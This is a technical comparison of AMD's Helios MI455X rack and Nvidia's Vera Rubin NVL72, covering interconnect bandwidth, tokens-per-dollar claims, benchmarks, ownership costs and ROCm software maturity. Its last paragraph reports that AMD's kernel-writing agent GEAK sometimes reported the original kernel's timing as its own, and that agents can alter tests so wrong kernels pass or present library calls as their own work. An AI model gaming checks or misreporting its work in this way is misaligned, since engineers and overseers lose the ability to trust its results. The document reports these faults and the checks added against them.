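| Bandwidth per GPU, each direction | 1.8 TB/s | 1.5 TB/s |
| Bandwidth per GPU, both directions | 3.6 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| Bandwidth per rack | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s |
| Arithmetic in the switches | none listed | 14.4 teraflops per tray in FP8 |

The last row can outweigh the others. In an ordinary all-reduce among 72 GPUs, each GPU sends almost twice as much data as it contributes, because the group first passes pieces around to add them and then passes the sums around. If the switch does the adding, each GPU sends its numbers once and receives the total once. For 1 GB of numbers per GPU, the theoretical times are:

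Helios: 1.97 GB ÷ 1.8 TB/s = 1.1 milliseconds

Vera Rubin: 1 GB ÷ 1.5 TB/s = 0.67 milliseconds

Nvidia's switches look fast enough to process data as quickly as the GPUs send it. Tom's Hardware lists 14.4 teraflops for each switch tray, or about 130 trillion operations a second across nine trays. At full speed, 72 GPUs send 108 trillion FP8 numbers a second. Real programs will gain less than this calculation suggests, but Vera Rubin could still finish a large all-reduce well ahead of Helios, despite its slower links.

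Which rack has the advantage depends on how engineers split the model. Tensor parallelism relies on all-reduce, so it favors Nvidia. Expert parallelism relies on all-to-all, and sending tokens to their experts involves no addition, so Helios keeps its 20% lead in bandwidth at that step. Tom's Hardware lists expert routing among the operations that Nvidia's switches speed up, but any saving from addition has to come when the experts' results are sent back to be summed.

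### The argument over Ethernet

The first Helios racks that manufacturers showed in public, at the Computex fair in Taipei, all used UALoE. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* (2026) called this the one major catch. Because Ethernet is a general-purpose network, the article predicted higher latency, more protocol overhead and less predictable timing than on a dedicated network. It predicted that large training jobs that need all 72 GPUs would suffer most. The article based these predictions on Ethernet's design and gave no measurements of Helios.

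Lost data is a particular problem in a scale-up network because a packet may be part of a memory read that a GPU is waiting for. An ordinary Ethernet switch may drop a packet when its queue is full, and the sender resends it later. APNIC explains that resending adds delay and disturbs the synchronization between GPUs, while an uncorrected error can abort the program. To be able to resend, each chip must also keep a copy of everything it has sent until the receiver confirms its arrival. At 14.4 terabits a second and a 2-microsecond round trip, this copy takes 3.6 MB per MI455X. That much memory is practical, but the network still has to avoid most losses.

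AMD replied at the July launch. Its *Resilient Scale-Up Networking Built for Production AI* (2026) argues that a single switch between any two GPUs minimizes latency and helps manage congestion, and that standard Ethernet chips are mature and proven. AMD also says the network handles brief link faults without dropping packets.

Putting a single switch between any two GPUs removes one cause of unpredictable delays, because GPUs never compete for a link between two switches. Traffic can still queue when many GPUs send tokens to the same popular expert. NVLink also puts one switch between any two GPUs, so AMD's layout only matches Nvidia's in this respect. AMD published no latency figure, so its reply doesn't answer the main objection.

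If each one-way trip took 1 microsecond longer over UALoE than over NVLink, every token from DeepSeek-V3 would arrive about 0.12 milliseconds later, because 58 of the model's 61 layers send tokens to experts and back. A user who receives 50 tokens a second would lose 0.6% of that speed, one who receives 200 would lose 2.3%, and one who receives 1,000 would lose about 10%. Tensor parallelism would add trips and increase these losses. Ethernet's latency is probably a minor handicap for ordinary chat services and a serious one only for the fastest. In training, messages are larger, so a fixed delay matters less, but irregular delays do more harm because the whole group waits for the slowest GPU.

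SemiAnalysis objects that UALoE isn't real UALink, an industry consortium's open alternative to NVLink with its own switches. According to Chen and colleagues, AMD had to use Broadcom's Ethernet chips because UALink switches from Marvell and Astera Labs wouldn't be ready by late 2026, but they still expected the network to compete with NVLink on bandwidth. Shan and colleagues, writing for the same firm a year later, treat UALoE as AMD's equivalent of NVLink and note that AMD has contributed many of its protocols to the consortium in some form. Whether UALoE counts as UALink therefore matters more for a buyer's choice of suppliers than for speed.

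Measurements could settle the question of speed, but no public test of the Helios scale-up network had appeared by early December 2026. The day after the launch, Burke (2026) noted in *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* that neither rack had independent production benchmarks. SemiAnalysis lists MI455X racks in its InferenceX benchmark for comparison with Nvidia's as they reach the market.

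Until then, a buyer can ask the supplier to time all-reduce and all-to-all on all 72 GPUs, with messages from 100 KB to 1 GB. The slowest 1% of runs are as important as the average, and the results will depend partly on AMD's communication library. Results from Meta may not apply to other buyers, because most of Meta's orders are for a version of the GPU with half the compute chiplets and half the memory stacks, and its racks use six switches of 51.2 terabits per second each.

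### Bandwidth between racks

For traffic between racks, each MI455X can have up to three of AMD's Vulcano network cards, which run at 800 gigabits a second. AMD (2026) bases its claim of 50% more scale-out bandwidth on both companies' published specifications. The figures count traffic in both directions:

Helios: 3 × 800 Gb/s = 0.3 TB/s per GPU, × 72 GPUs × 2 directions = 43.2 TB/s

Vera Rubin: 2 × 800 Gb/s = 0.2 TB/s per GPU, × 72 GPUs × 2 directions = 28.8 TB/s

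The claim was correct in July. In October, Nvidia raised its figure from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s, as PCWPlus reported, which cuts AMD's lead to 33%. The extra 3.6 TB/s is exactly what one more 800-gigabit card in each of the 18 trays would add. It probably comes from Nvidia's BlueField-4 cards, which handle storage and other traffic outside the GPU network. The original comparison still looks fair for traffic between GPUs.

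Few buyers are likely to get this advantage, however. Shan and colleagues expect most Helios racks to have two Vulcano cards per GPU, which gives 28.8 TB/s, the same as Nvidia's GPU network. A quotation for Helios should state the number of cards per GPU, since the 43 TB/s figure applies only to racks with three.

The third card matters most when training runs across many racks. Suppose each rack holds one copy of a 1-trillion-parameter model and averages its gradients with the other racks. At 16 bits each, the gradients take up 2 TB, or 28 GB per GPU, and each GPU has to send about twice that. This takes 0.28 seconds with two cards per GPU and 0.19 seconds with three. Software can hide much of that time by sending the gradients for some layers while the GPUs are still computing others.

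In AMD's simulation of 8,000 MI455Xs training a large mixture-of-experts model in FP8, the third network card shortened the job by up to 13%. Since the card cuts transfer times by a third, a 13% saving implies that the GPUs spent about 39% of the job waiting for the network between racks. A well-tuned training program should spend less time waiting and so gain less from the card.

AMD also claims up to 33% lower switching costs, but its own prices show a saving of 25%. Its footnote lists a network for 32,000 GPUs at $93 million, against $124 million with a competitor's cards, and AMD gets 33% by dividing the difference by the lower price. These totals also include cables and optical parts, and the switches alone are only about 17% cheaper. The parts list has one 1.6-terabit port per GPU, so the cheaper network has no more bandwidth than Nvidia's, and AMD's claimed 50% bandwidth lead applies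 to a different configuration.

Bandwidth is also easy to waste in a large cluster. Training produces a few very heavy streams of data, and ordinary Ethernet assigns each stream to one path, so two streams can share a crowded path while others are empty. Vulcano cards spread each stream's packets over all the paths and steer them away from congestion. The cards write packets directly into GPU memory in whatever order they arrive and resend only lost packets. Nvidia's ConnectX cards and Spectrum-X switches solve the same problem, so Vulcano gives AMD no clear lead. Shan and colleagues estimate that such a network would cost about $8,000 per GPU for a cluster of 131,000 MI455Xs, or $576,000 per rack.

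### What a buyer can replace

AMD describes Helios as open "at every layer". StorageReview adds that every specification in the design is available to download, so a large cloud company can build its own version. A published specification lets other companies make a part, but a buyer can replace that part only once someone sells an alternative.

| Layer | What is open | What a buyer can choose |
|---|---|---|
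| Scale-up network | the UALink specification and standard Ethernet | who makes the switch tray, but not the switch chip |
| Scale-out network | Ultra Ethernet, an industry standard | switches from several makers, and network cards that AMD has approved |
| Rack | Meta's Open Rack Wide design | who builds the rack |
| Software | the source code of ROCm | whether to modify it |

For the scale-up network, a customer's choice extends to who supplies the switch tray, its management software and its support. One supplier is HPE, an American server maker that owns the network company Juniper. In June 2026, it announced the Juniper QFX5252, a switch tray "for AMD Helios" (HPE, 2026). An earlier announcement, in December 2025, described a purpose-built switch that HPE developed with Broadcom.

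The switch chip would be Broadcom's either way. Shan and colleagues say that no other company is selling a 100-terabit switch chip with 200-gigabit lanes, and Broadcom makes the retimers as well. A Helios buyer therefore avoids depending on Nvidia's switches but depends on Broadcom's chips instead. The standard chip is also an imperfect fit for the rack, with 80 of its 512 lanes unused. Nvidia designed its own switch for 72 GPUs, with no unused lanes.

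Switches for true UALink would give buyers a real alternative, but probably too late for this generation. Tom's Hardware said the supply of switches would probably limit UALink, and reported that Astera Labs expected to deliver its first UALink products in 2026. In its June article, it said that Helios racks with true UALink would follow, but doubted that many would sell, because AMD's next generation is due in 2027 and operators rarely replace the network in a rack they already have.

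They might even lose bandwidth. Shan and colleagues list the MI455X's lanes at 128 gigabits a second for UALink and 212 for UALoE, about 200 of which carry data. If a UALink version used the same 72 lanes, each GPU would have about 1.15 TB/s in each direction, instead of 1.8 TB/s with UALoE.

Burke's longer-term argument for openness is that cloud companies can replace switches, network cards and eventually the GPUs themselves without giving up the rack design, whereas NVLink ties them to Nvidia's plans. This is already a practical benefit for network cards and scale-out switches, but it's still a hope for GPUs. Helios is the first system to use Open Rack Wide, and Shan and colleagues expect AMD's own next generation to join 256 GPUs across three racks, which would need a different scale-up network.

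Having several suppliers also makes it harder to tell which one is responsible for a fault. A signal between two GPUs in an HPE rack may pass through an AMD chip, a cable from another company, a Broadcom retimer and a Broadcom switch in a Juniper tray, while AMD's Fabric Manager software controls the route. Nvidia designs the GPU, the switch and the protocol itself. A contract for Helios should therefore name one company that must find and repair any fault in the scale-up network, whoever made the part.

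## Checking the claim of 30% more tokens per dollar

AMD's claim that Helios produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin is a forecast. AMD estimated how fast both racks would run one model and what an hour on each would cost, and about half of the claimed advantage comes from Helios's lower estimated hourly cost. The hardware makes a lead of about 20% plausible for services that generate text at moderate speed, but it is weak evidence about the fastest services. No published test had compared the two racks by early December 2026.

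### What AMD calculated

The workload is Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with 1 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each request has 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. The output is long because the model reasons at length before it answers. AMD modelled Helios's throughput at low, medium and high interactivity, which is the number of tokens per second each user receives. For Vera Rubin, it used modelled figures that Nvidia had published. AMD probably chose this workload because Nvidia had already modelled it.

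AMD got the 30% figure by adding prices to this comparison. It combined the throughput at the three levels and compared it with a projected hourly price for each rack's GPUs, "based on market conditions". The footnotes give neither the prices nor the separate results.

AMD also claimed up to 15% more tokens per second per GPU than Vera Rubin, as TechFinitive's *AMD lays down gauntlet to Nvidia with release of Instinct MI455X* (2026) reported from the launch. Both racks have 72 GPUs, so a buyer can work backward to the price:

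tokens-per-dollar ratio = throughput ratio ÷ price ratio

Equal throughput: 1.00 ÷ 1.30 = 0.77, so Helios must cost 23% less per hour

15% more throughput: 1.15 ÷ 1.30 = 0.88, so Helios must cost 12% less per hour

If both racks cost the same per hour, AMD's throughput figure would give Helios 15% more tokens per dollar, half the claimed 30%. If Helios cost 5% more, the advantage would be about 10%.

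How the three levels are combined also matters. A rack produces far more tokens when it serves many users slowly than when it serves a few users quickly. Suppose Vera Rubin produced 10,000, 3,000 and 300 tokens a second per GPU at the three levels, and Helios produced 12,000, 3,000 and 150. Adding the three figures would put Helios 14% ahead, even though it produced only half as many tokens as Vera Rubin at high interactivity. AMD claims the lead at all three levels, but a company that sells fast responses needs the figure for the speed it offers.

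The projected prices are also hard to rely on. AMD made the projection before any customer had a rack. A rental price includes the cloud company's profit and depends on demand, so Helios could be cheap to rent because few customers want it. That would help customers who rent the GPUs but hurt the cloud companies that had bought the racks.

### What the specifications predict

Inference begins with prefill, in which the GPU processes all the tokens in a prompt together. Each weight it reads is used for thousands of tokens, so the limit is usually arithmetic speed. During decode, the GPU has to reread the weights and caches for every new token, which usually makes memory bandwidth the limit. Memory capacity limits how many users the GPU can serve at once.

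AMD's workload depends mostly on decode. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its weights for each token, with two operations per weight. It compresses its cache as DeepSeek-V3 does, to about 70 KB per token, so a user's cache averages 2.5 GB while the model writes its answer.

Prefill: 2 × 32 billion × 32,000 tokens ≈ 2 million billion operations

Decode: 8,000 tokens × 2.5 GB ≈ 20 TB of memory reads

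The table divides these amounts by each GPU's peak speed. It shows Rubin with its bandwidth before and after Nvidia's October correction.

| GPU time per request | MI455X | Rubin at 22 TB/s (July) | Rubin at 19.2 TB/s (since October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 0.05 s | 0.06 s | 0.06 s |
| Decode | 0.87 s | 0.92 s | 1.05 s |
| Total | 0.92 s | 0.97 s | 1.11 s |
| Throughput lead of the MI455X | – | 6% | 21% |

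These are best-case times for a GPU with many users, and they leave out network traffic, the reading of weights and part of the arithmetic. The omissions affect the ratios less than the times. If prefill took ten times as long, the MI455X's lead would still be 9% on the July figures and 19% on the current ones. AMD's claim of up to 15% was therefore somewhat high in July, but it is low now that Nvidia has made its correction.

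The prediction fails at high interactivity. At 300 tokens a second per user, a GPU has 3.3 milliseconds for each token. If the operator spreads Kimi K2 over a whole rack in a 4-bit format, each GPU holds 7 GB of weights. Reading those weights and one user's cache takes 0.41 milliseconds on an MI455X and 0.49 on a Rubin. Most of the remaining time goes to network delays and the overhead of starting thousands of small calculations. AMD's bandwidth lead saves less than 0.1 milliseconds per token, and one extra microsecond of delay on each trip through the Helios network would cancel that saving.

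Rubin also has a feature, with no equivalent on the MI455X, that could help at these speeds. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, describe a mode in which the GPU stores weights at about 3.1 bits each and expands them during the multiplication. The GPU would then read about a quarter less weight data than with MXFP4, but the effect on accuracy will depend on how engineers prepare each model.

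Agents put more pressure on memory capacity than AMD's workload does. Shan and colleagues recorded about three months of their own firm's sessions with coding agents. The median request had 140,000 tokens of input and 396 of output, and a system with unlimited memory would have had 99.2% of the input in its cache. On Kimi K2, the cache for 140,000 tokens takes up 9.8 GB, so an MI455X has room for 43 of them and a Rubin GPU for 28.

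With the cache in place, an MI455X needs at least 0.17 seconds for the median request, nearly all of it for decode. If the cache is lost and the GPU has to process all 140,000 tokens again, the request takes 0.39 seconds. Helios could therefore lead by more than 21% on agents when Vera Rubin runs out of HBM. The size of that lead depends on how well Vera Rubin can use its faster CPU link to keep idle caches in CPU memory.

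### The 34-fold gain over the MI355X

One of AMD's performance claims does rest partly on measurements. In its main launch release, AMD (2026) claimed that the MI455X has 34 times the token throughput of the MI355X on DeepSeek V4 Flash in FP4, based on "measurements and calculations". According to xpu.pub's *Ain’t Too Proud*, the gain ranges from 4 to 34 times and is largest at high speeds per user.

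The MI455X has four times the FP4 arithmetic of the MI355X, 2.9 times the memory bandwidth and 3.4 times the scale-up bandwidth. Those gains fit the low end of the range, but no part of the hardware improved 34-fold. The high end probably comes from a speed that the MI355X can barely reach. Its output there is close to zero, so even a moderate result from the MI455X makes the ratio very large.

AMD also claimed that the MI455X produces up to 18 times more tokens per dollar than the MI355X. If both maximums apply at the same speed, the formula gives a price ratio of 34 ÷ 18 = 1.9, so AMD expects an hour on an MI455X to cost almost twice as much as an hour on an MI355X. Neither number helps a buyer choose between Helios and Vera Rubin, because both compare one AMD chip with another.

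### Test results for Vera Rubin

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, reported the first detailed results for Vera Rubin the day before the Helios launch. It said Vera Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 NVL72, at about 150 tokens a second per user. The test used DeepSeek R1, an older model with 671 billion parameters, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. CoreWeave expected further gains from tuning.

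Ibarra and colleagues found that the tenfold figure depended on an old baseline. CoreWeave had compared Vera Rubin with GB200 results from 2025, and Nvidia's software had improved a lot since then. They compared the same Vera Rubin data with July 2026 results for the GB300 NVL72, Nvidia's best rack before Vera Rubin:

- Up to 100 tokens a second per user, Vera Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt.
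- At around 200, it produced about four times as many.
- At 300, it produced 5.4 times as many, but the GB300 was at the very last speed it could manage.

The test rack was a pre-production sample from Dell, not networked to other racks, and each request was a standalone question. Ibarra and colleagues thought Vera Rubin's larger memory bandwidth should help it more on newer, bigger models. They were just as critical of AMD for still using GPT-OSS 120B, a small and dated model, in its MI455X performance figures.

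Their cost figures also imply that a rack serves few users at the highest speeds. At 350 tokens a second per user, they put Vera Rubin's cost at $4.18 per million output tokens, with each GPU costing $3.57 an hour. That works out to 237 tokens a second per GPU, or about two users for every three GPUs. At 300 tokens a second, each GPU serves roughly one user. A service with so few users per GPU would get almost no benefit from Helios's extra memory.

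MLPerf, a benchmark suite from the industry consortium MLCommons, has since provided more formal results. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a 72-GPU Vera Rubin system was 95% faster than the GB300 in the September 2026 inference round. This gain was smaller than the specifications predict, since Rubin has about 2.3 times the dense FP4 speed and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of the GB300's GPU. A 15% or 21% lead in specifications could easily disappear in the same way. Nvidia's software alone had raised results by up to 1.6 times since the previous round, a much larger change than AMD's claimed lead.

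Vera Rubin entered two more MLPerf benchmarks on November 16. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reported more than ten times the previous generation's throughput per watt on Endpoints, which tests inference for agents. On the training benchmark, Nvidia (2026) reported up to twice the performance of Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in the GB300.

Nvidia's largest claim comes from AgentX, the part of SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark that replays recorded sessions of coding agents, including the pauses while tools run. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 160 tokens a second per user, Nvidia measured up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as on the GB300. Nvidia ran the test itself and published the result while SemiAnalysis's review was pending.

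Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* also claims a cost per token up to 35 times lower. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin GPU costs 51% more per hour than a GB300 GPU, so it would have to produce 53 times as many tokens per hour to cut the cost per token 35-fold. As with AMD's 34-fold figure, the comparison was probably made at a speed the older product can barely sustain. Long agent sessions may also overflow the GB300's memory and force it to process old text again.

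### The missing results for Helios

Both companies promised to submit their racks to InferenceX, where SemiAnalysis can check the results and compare them on the same workload. In July, Ibarra and colleagues reported that Nvidia had committed to submitting in the third quarter of 2026 and that AMD had committed to submitting a 72-GPU MI455X system, but they gave no date for AMD's submission. As of early December, AMD doesn't appear to have published an InferenceX result for Helios.

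Helios was also absent from the September MLPerf round. AMD instead entered 512 of its older MI355X GPUs, as Schilling (2026) noted in the headline of *MLPerf Inference v6.1*. That cluster had the highest total output on DeepSeek R1, but Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 entries used 288 GPUs and its Vera Rubin entry used 72.

One article, *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar* (Hart, 2026), reports that the MI455X reached 21,333 tokens a second per GPU on DeepSeek R1 in MLPerf's "Offline" test in November, up to 30% ahead of Vera Rubin. It attributes the comparison to AMD. The date is hard to reconcile with the MLPerf calendar, because Offline is a mode of the inference benchmark, which had its round in September, and the November results were for Training and Endpoints. A buyer shouldn't rely on this number unless AMD or MLCommons can point to the entry.

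### Rack prices and the cost of ownership

For a company that buys its racks, the calculation should use the cost of ownership instead of AMD's projected rental prices. This cost spreads the purchase price over the rack's working life and adds electricity, building and other running costs. Ibarra and colleagues estimate it at $3.57 per GPU-hour for Vera Rubin, $2.36 for the GB300 and $1.84 for the GB200. The table shows the most Helios could cost, before any equity deal, and still deliver 30% more tokens per dollar.

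| Helios throughput against Vera Rubin | Highest cost per GPU-hour for a 30% advantage |
|---|---|
| Equal | $2.75 |
| 6% higher (July specifications) | $2.91 |
| 15% higher (AMD's claim) | $3.16 |
| 21% higher (current specifications) | $3.32 |

*AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives a price of $5 million to $5.5 million for a Helios rack. This is a press figure and real quotations will vary, but it is enough for a rough estimate of $69,000 to $76,000 per GPU, or $1.59 to $1.74 an hour over five years of continuous use.

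Three other costs are fairly easy to estimate. The network between racks adds about $0.18 an hour, based on Shan and colleagues' figure of $8,000 per GPU. Interest at 8% adds about $0.33 if the company pays off the rack steadily. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $0.27 if Helios uses as much power as Vera Rubin. Ibarra and colleagues' figures imply that Vera Rubin uses 3.4 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling.

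That brings Helios to between $2.37 and $2.52 per GPU-hour before the building, staff and repairs. With 15% more throughput than Vera Rubin, it could cost up to $3.16 and still deliver 30% more tokens per dollar, which leaves $0.64 to $0.79 for those other costs. AMD's claim is therefore plausible at the reported price, even without an equity deal. If the rack lasts four years instead of five, though, the purchase price alone rises to between $1.98 and $2.18 per GPU-hour, and only $0.20 to $0.40 is left for the building, staff and repairs. Any comparison should assume the same lifetime for both racks, and the $3.57 for Vera Rubin depends on SemiAnalysis's own assumptions.

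Shan and colleagues also consider AMD competitive on total cost of ownership. In their most dramatic claims about cheap Helios tokens, they count the equity rebates for OpenAI and Meta, which an ordinary buyer won't get.

### Tests to run before relying on a ratio

AMD has explained why a vendor's ratio is a poor guide. Four months before the Helios launch, AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) objected to an Nvidia comparison that used FP4, a short prompt and aggressive speculative decoding. In speculative decoding, the system guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together. Using FP8 without speculative decoding, AMD found that its MI355X was cheaper per token than the GB300 at 60 or more tokens a second per user. AMD advised customers to test both platforms with their own model, context length, response speed and number of users, and offered to arrange the test.

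The same advice applies to AMD's 30%. A useful test would include these steps:

1. **Replay real traffic.** Record a few days of the service's own requests, including follow-up questions and the pauses while agents use tools. Random prompts of a fixed length don't show what happens when the memory fills up.
2. **Set the response speed first.** Decide how long a user may wait for the first token and how many tokens a second they should then receive. Increase the number of users until the rack misses either target, and repeat this for every speed the company plans to sell.
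3. **Check the answers as well as the speed.** Let each vendor choose its best number format and speculative decoding settings, but reject any setup that lowers the model's scores on the buyer's own tasks.
4. **Count the same things on both racks.** InferenceX normally divides output by the GPUs that do decode, while CoreWeave counted the prefill GPUs too. For a cost comparison, every GPU the company pays for has to count.
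5. **Run the test for weeks.** Use the software version that the vendor will support in production, and include the hours when the rack is down or running with fewer GPUs.
6. **Use written quotations.** The price should cover the network, installation and support, and name the exact GPU model.

The buyer can then put the results into the formula. If Helios turned out 10% faster and 5% cheaper per hour, but was available 97% of the time against 99% for Vera Rubin, its advantage would be:

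(1.10 ÷ 0.95) × (0.97 ÷ 0.99) = 1.13, or 13% more tokens per dollar

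## Running training and inference software on Helios

AMD's largest customers now run their own models on Helios, but the public software for the rack was unfinished at the July 2026 launch. That software could run a few models on small groups of GPUs but couldn't yet spread a model's experts across all 72 GPUs in the rack. No public account seems to describe a large training run on Helios.

### The layers between a model and the chip

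A model runs on a GPU through several layers of software. Most of these layers are called CUDA on Nvidia GPUs and ROCm on AMD GPUs. The kernels, in the middle, are small programs that each carry out one operation on the GPU, such as a matrix multiplication.

| Layer | What it does | Nvidia | AMD | Work in a move to ROCm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | describes the model, trains it or serves it to users | PyTorch, vLLM, SGLang | the same programs | install AMD's version, change settings |
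| Compiler | turns kernel code into instructions for the chip | CUDA compiler, Triton | HIP compiler, Triton | translate and recompile |
| Kernels | do the arithmetic | cuBLAS, cuDNN | AITER, hipBLASLt, Composable Kernel | rewrite the hand-tuned ones |
| Communication library | moves data between GPUs | NCCL | RCCL, MoRI | replace, retune, rewrite custom exchanges |
| Cluster management | assigns jobs and handles faults | Slurm, Kubernetes | the same, plus AMD's fabric and rack managers | new health checks and rack maps |

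A lab can keep most of its model code, because PyTorch accepts the same commands on both companies' GPUs. Ordinary kernels are also fairly easy to move, because AMD's kernel language, HIP, closely follows Nvidia's, and tools can translate much of the code automatically.

Code that engineers tuned by hand for one Nvidia chip takes the longest to port. A tuned kernel sets how many threads share a task, how large each multiplication is and when to load the next data from memory. These choices suit that chip, so a translated copy may give the right answer but run at a fraction of the speed. A few such kernels take up most of a large model's running time, so a port can be almost complete by lines of code and still be too slow to use.

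### InferenceX v2 and the older MI355X

The best public record of AMD's inference software concerns the MI355X, the eight-GPU generation before Helios. In February 2026, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, published SemiAnalysis's tests of close to 1,000 Nvidia and AMD GPUs. They concentrated on three optimizations that frontier labs use together:

- Disaggregated prefill processes prompts on one group of GPUs and generates answers on another, so a long prompt doesn't hold up other users. The first group has to send each finished KV cache to the second.
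- Wide expert parallelism spreads a model's experts over more GPUs than one server holds.
- FP4 is the 4-bit number format described earlier.

AMD's MI355X roughly matched the B200, Nvidia's Blackwell chip for eight-GPU servers, when both ran disaggregated prefill in FP8 with SGLang. AMD's FP4 results on a single server were decent.

AMD's results were much weaker when FP4 was combined with disaggregated prefill. On requests with 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, the MI355X barely beat the B200, even though only the MI355X was using speculative decoding. At high speeds per user, the MI355X was slower when the work was split over several servers than when it ran on one, although SemiAnalysis and AMD both predicted a gain in their modeling. Patel and colleagues blamed poorly optimized kernels and communication code, and said AMD was more than six months behind.

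The article is less clear about wide expert parallelism. Its summary says AMD used it in the competitive FP8 result, but the detailed account says no MI355X configuration spread experts over more than eight GPUs. The tests therefore showed that AMD had trouble combining two of the three techniques, but gave little evidence of how its software would handle the third.

A shortage of test machines explains part of the delay. In February, vLLM had no automated tests on the MI355X, and its latest official release crashed on that GPU. Its developers needed at least 20 more machines for each of three AMD GPU models to make vLLM as usable on AMD as on Nvidia.

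### Progress on the MI355X by July

By the Helios launch, Shan and colleagues gave AMD a "great chance of success", up from the zero chance they gave it in their first article on its software. In June, SGLang began nightly tests of disaggregated DeepSeek-V4 on two MI355X servers, in both FP8 and FP4, and it added Kimi K2.6 in July. On DeepSeek-R1, disaggregated serving now produced two to three times the throughput of a single server at the same speed per user. However, many of AMD's other multi-server setups were still no better than one server, or only slightly better.

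Some combinations also gave wrong answers. Before March, DeepSeek-R1 split in one particular way scored almost zero on GSM8K, a set of school math problems on which it normally scores about 95%. AMD fixed that fault. Another setup produced fluent but wrong text because a kernel added its results to uncleared memory. AMD patched it in June, but at exactly 64 simultaneous requests the score still dropped from 94% to about 80%. AMD attributed the drop to rounding in rare cases and declined to prioritize a fix.

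A speed test alone would have missed all three faults. An accuracy test would also have missed the last one if run with a different number of users, so a buyer should test accuracy at every load the service will handle.

### The MI455X instruction set

Little of this tuning carries over to Helios automatically. The MI455X has a different instruction set (the basic commands a chip can execute) from the MI355X, so AMD has to write and test separate kernels for each. Nvidia has an easier transition because Rubin's instructions are very similar to Blackwell's.

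Shan and colleagues call the new instruction set a clone of the one in Hopper, Nvidia's generation before Blackwell. They point to three similarities:

- The MI455X runs threads in groups of 32, as Nvidia's GPUs do. The MI355X uses groups of 64.
- One large shared cache replaces the two levels of earlier AMD chips, which kernel writers found hard to manage.
- A new unit, the Tensor Data Mover, copies blocks of data from HBM into the fast memory beside the arithmetic units without using the threads' registers. Hopper has an almost identical unit.

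*AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026) also describes major changes to the compute unit. "Clone" refers to the design, however, and a program compiled for Hopper won't run on the MI455X. An engineer can keep a Hopper kernel's plan, including how it divides the work and when it fetches data, but has to rewrite the innermost loop because the MI455X multiplies smaller blocks and gives each thread up to four times as many registers.

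On Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, some multiplications are so large that two of the GPU's processing units share each one. Shan and colleagues doubt that the MI455X has an equivalent, so a lab whose best kernels are for Blackwell would probably have to start from its older Hopper versions when writing kernels for the MI455X.

Model files should be easier to move to Helios. According to Shan and colleagues, the MI455X can read NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, directly, and AMD has released a matrix kernel for it. A lab may not need to convert its weights to MXFP4, but it still has to check the model's answers.

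### The public Helios code at the launch and since

AMD's launch release said that PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang were "already enabled on MI455X". Shan and colleagues examined the public code that week and found that this support was at very different stages of completion.

PyTorch had added support for the MI455X in mid-July, but only for a version of ROCm that AMD had not yet released, so customers could not install a package that used it. Some of the most valuable kernels were missing or stopped with an error. SGLang's July 22 build had no test on the chip, and its copy of MoRI, the library that sends tokens to their experts, was too old to support it. Developers had four models working in vLLM on a simulator and early chips, but the results were unstable.

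None of these programs could use wide expert parallelism on Helios, the technique that gains most from a 72-GPU rack. Shan and colleagues expected it to work in SGLang once AMD connected newer MoRI code that already existed. AMD's plans for MoRI at rack scale depended on five or six engineers.

AMD and its largest customers probably had more software than the public code shows. AMD lists results in a footnote to its launch release from its own July tests of another GPU with ROCm 7.14, the version PyTorch's developers were waiting for. OpenAI and Anthropic also have their own serving software and can get help from AMD's engineers. A smaller company that depends on vLLM or SGLang has to judge Helios by the public versions.

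AMD had planned to start nightly public tests of both programs on the MI455X by the launch. It missed that date, and Shan and colleagues heard that the new target was October at the latest. A buyer can check the public repositories to see whether those tests are running, which models they cover and whether a failed test blocks a change from being merged, since tests that developers can ignore give much weaker protection.

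The software for the older GPUs continued to improve. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reported that AMD submitted no DeepSeek-R1 result to the MLPerf inference benchmark in April. AMD submitted one in September, according to its *Posts tagged MLPerf*.

Su said on November 3 that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first Helios racks online and that customers were running their latest models (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). She called the performance "very strong" but gave no figures. Two weeks later, Peddie (2026) wrote in *AMD targets cloud training and inference* that buyers still needed benchmarks of real applications.

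### Triton, ROCm.ai and kernels written by AI

AMD's first remedy is to reduce chip-specific code. Engineers can write kernels in OpenAI's Triton, a language similar to Python, and its compiler produces instructions for either company's GPUs. OpenAI and AMD are using Triton to tune GPT-type models for the MI455X. But engineers still have to adjust block sizes and memory use for each chip to get full speed.

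AMD's second remedy is to have AI write and tune the code. At the launch, it introduced ROCm.ai, which gives coding agents such as Claude and Codex instructions and tools for AMD's hardware. Constellation Research's *AMD makes case for integrated Helios AI stack with new GPUs, CPUs* (2026) also lists a single command-line tool for ROCm among the updates.

In the system Shan and colleagues describe, a program called Hyperloom measures a running service and finds the kernels that take the most time. An agent called GEAK writes replacements, and Hyperloom keeps one only if the whole service gets faster. On the MI355X, one rewrite made a model 21.8% faster from end to end. The agent did much less well on the grouped multiplications in mixture-of-experts layers, which are among the kernels most important for Helios. The gain there stalled at about 10%.

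Much of the work went into checking the results. At first, GEAK sometimes timed the original kernel and reported that speed as the new kernel's. An agent can also change the test so that a wrong kernel passes, or call an existing library and present the result as its own. AMD added checks for all three problems.

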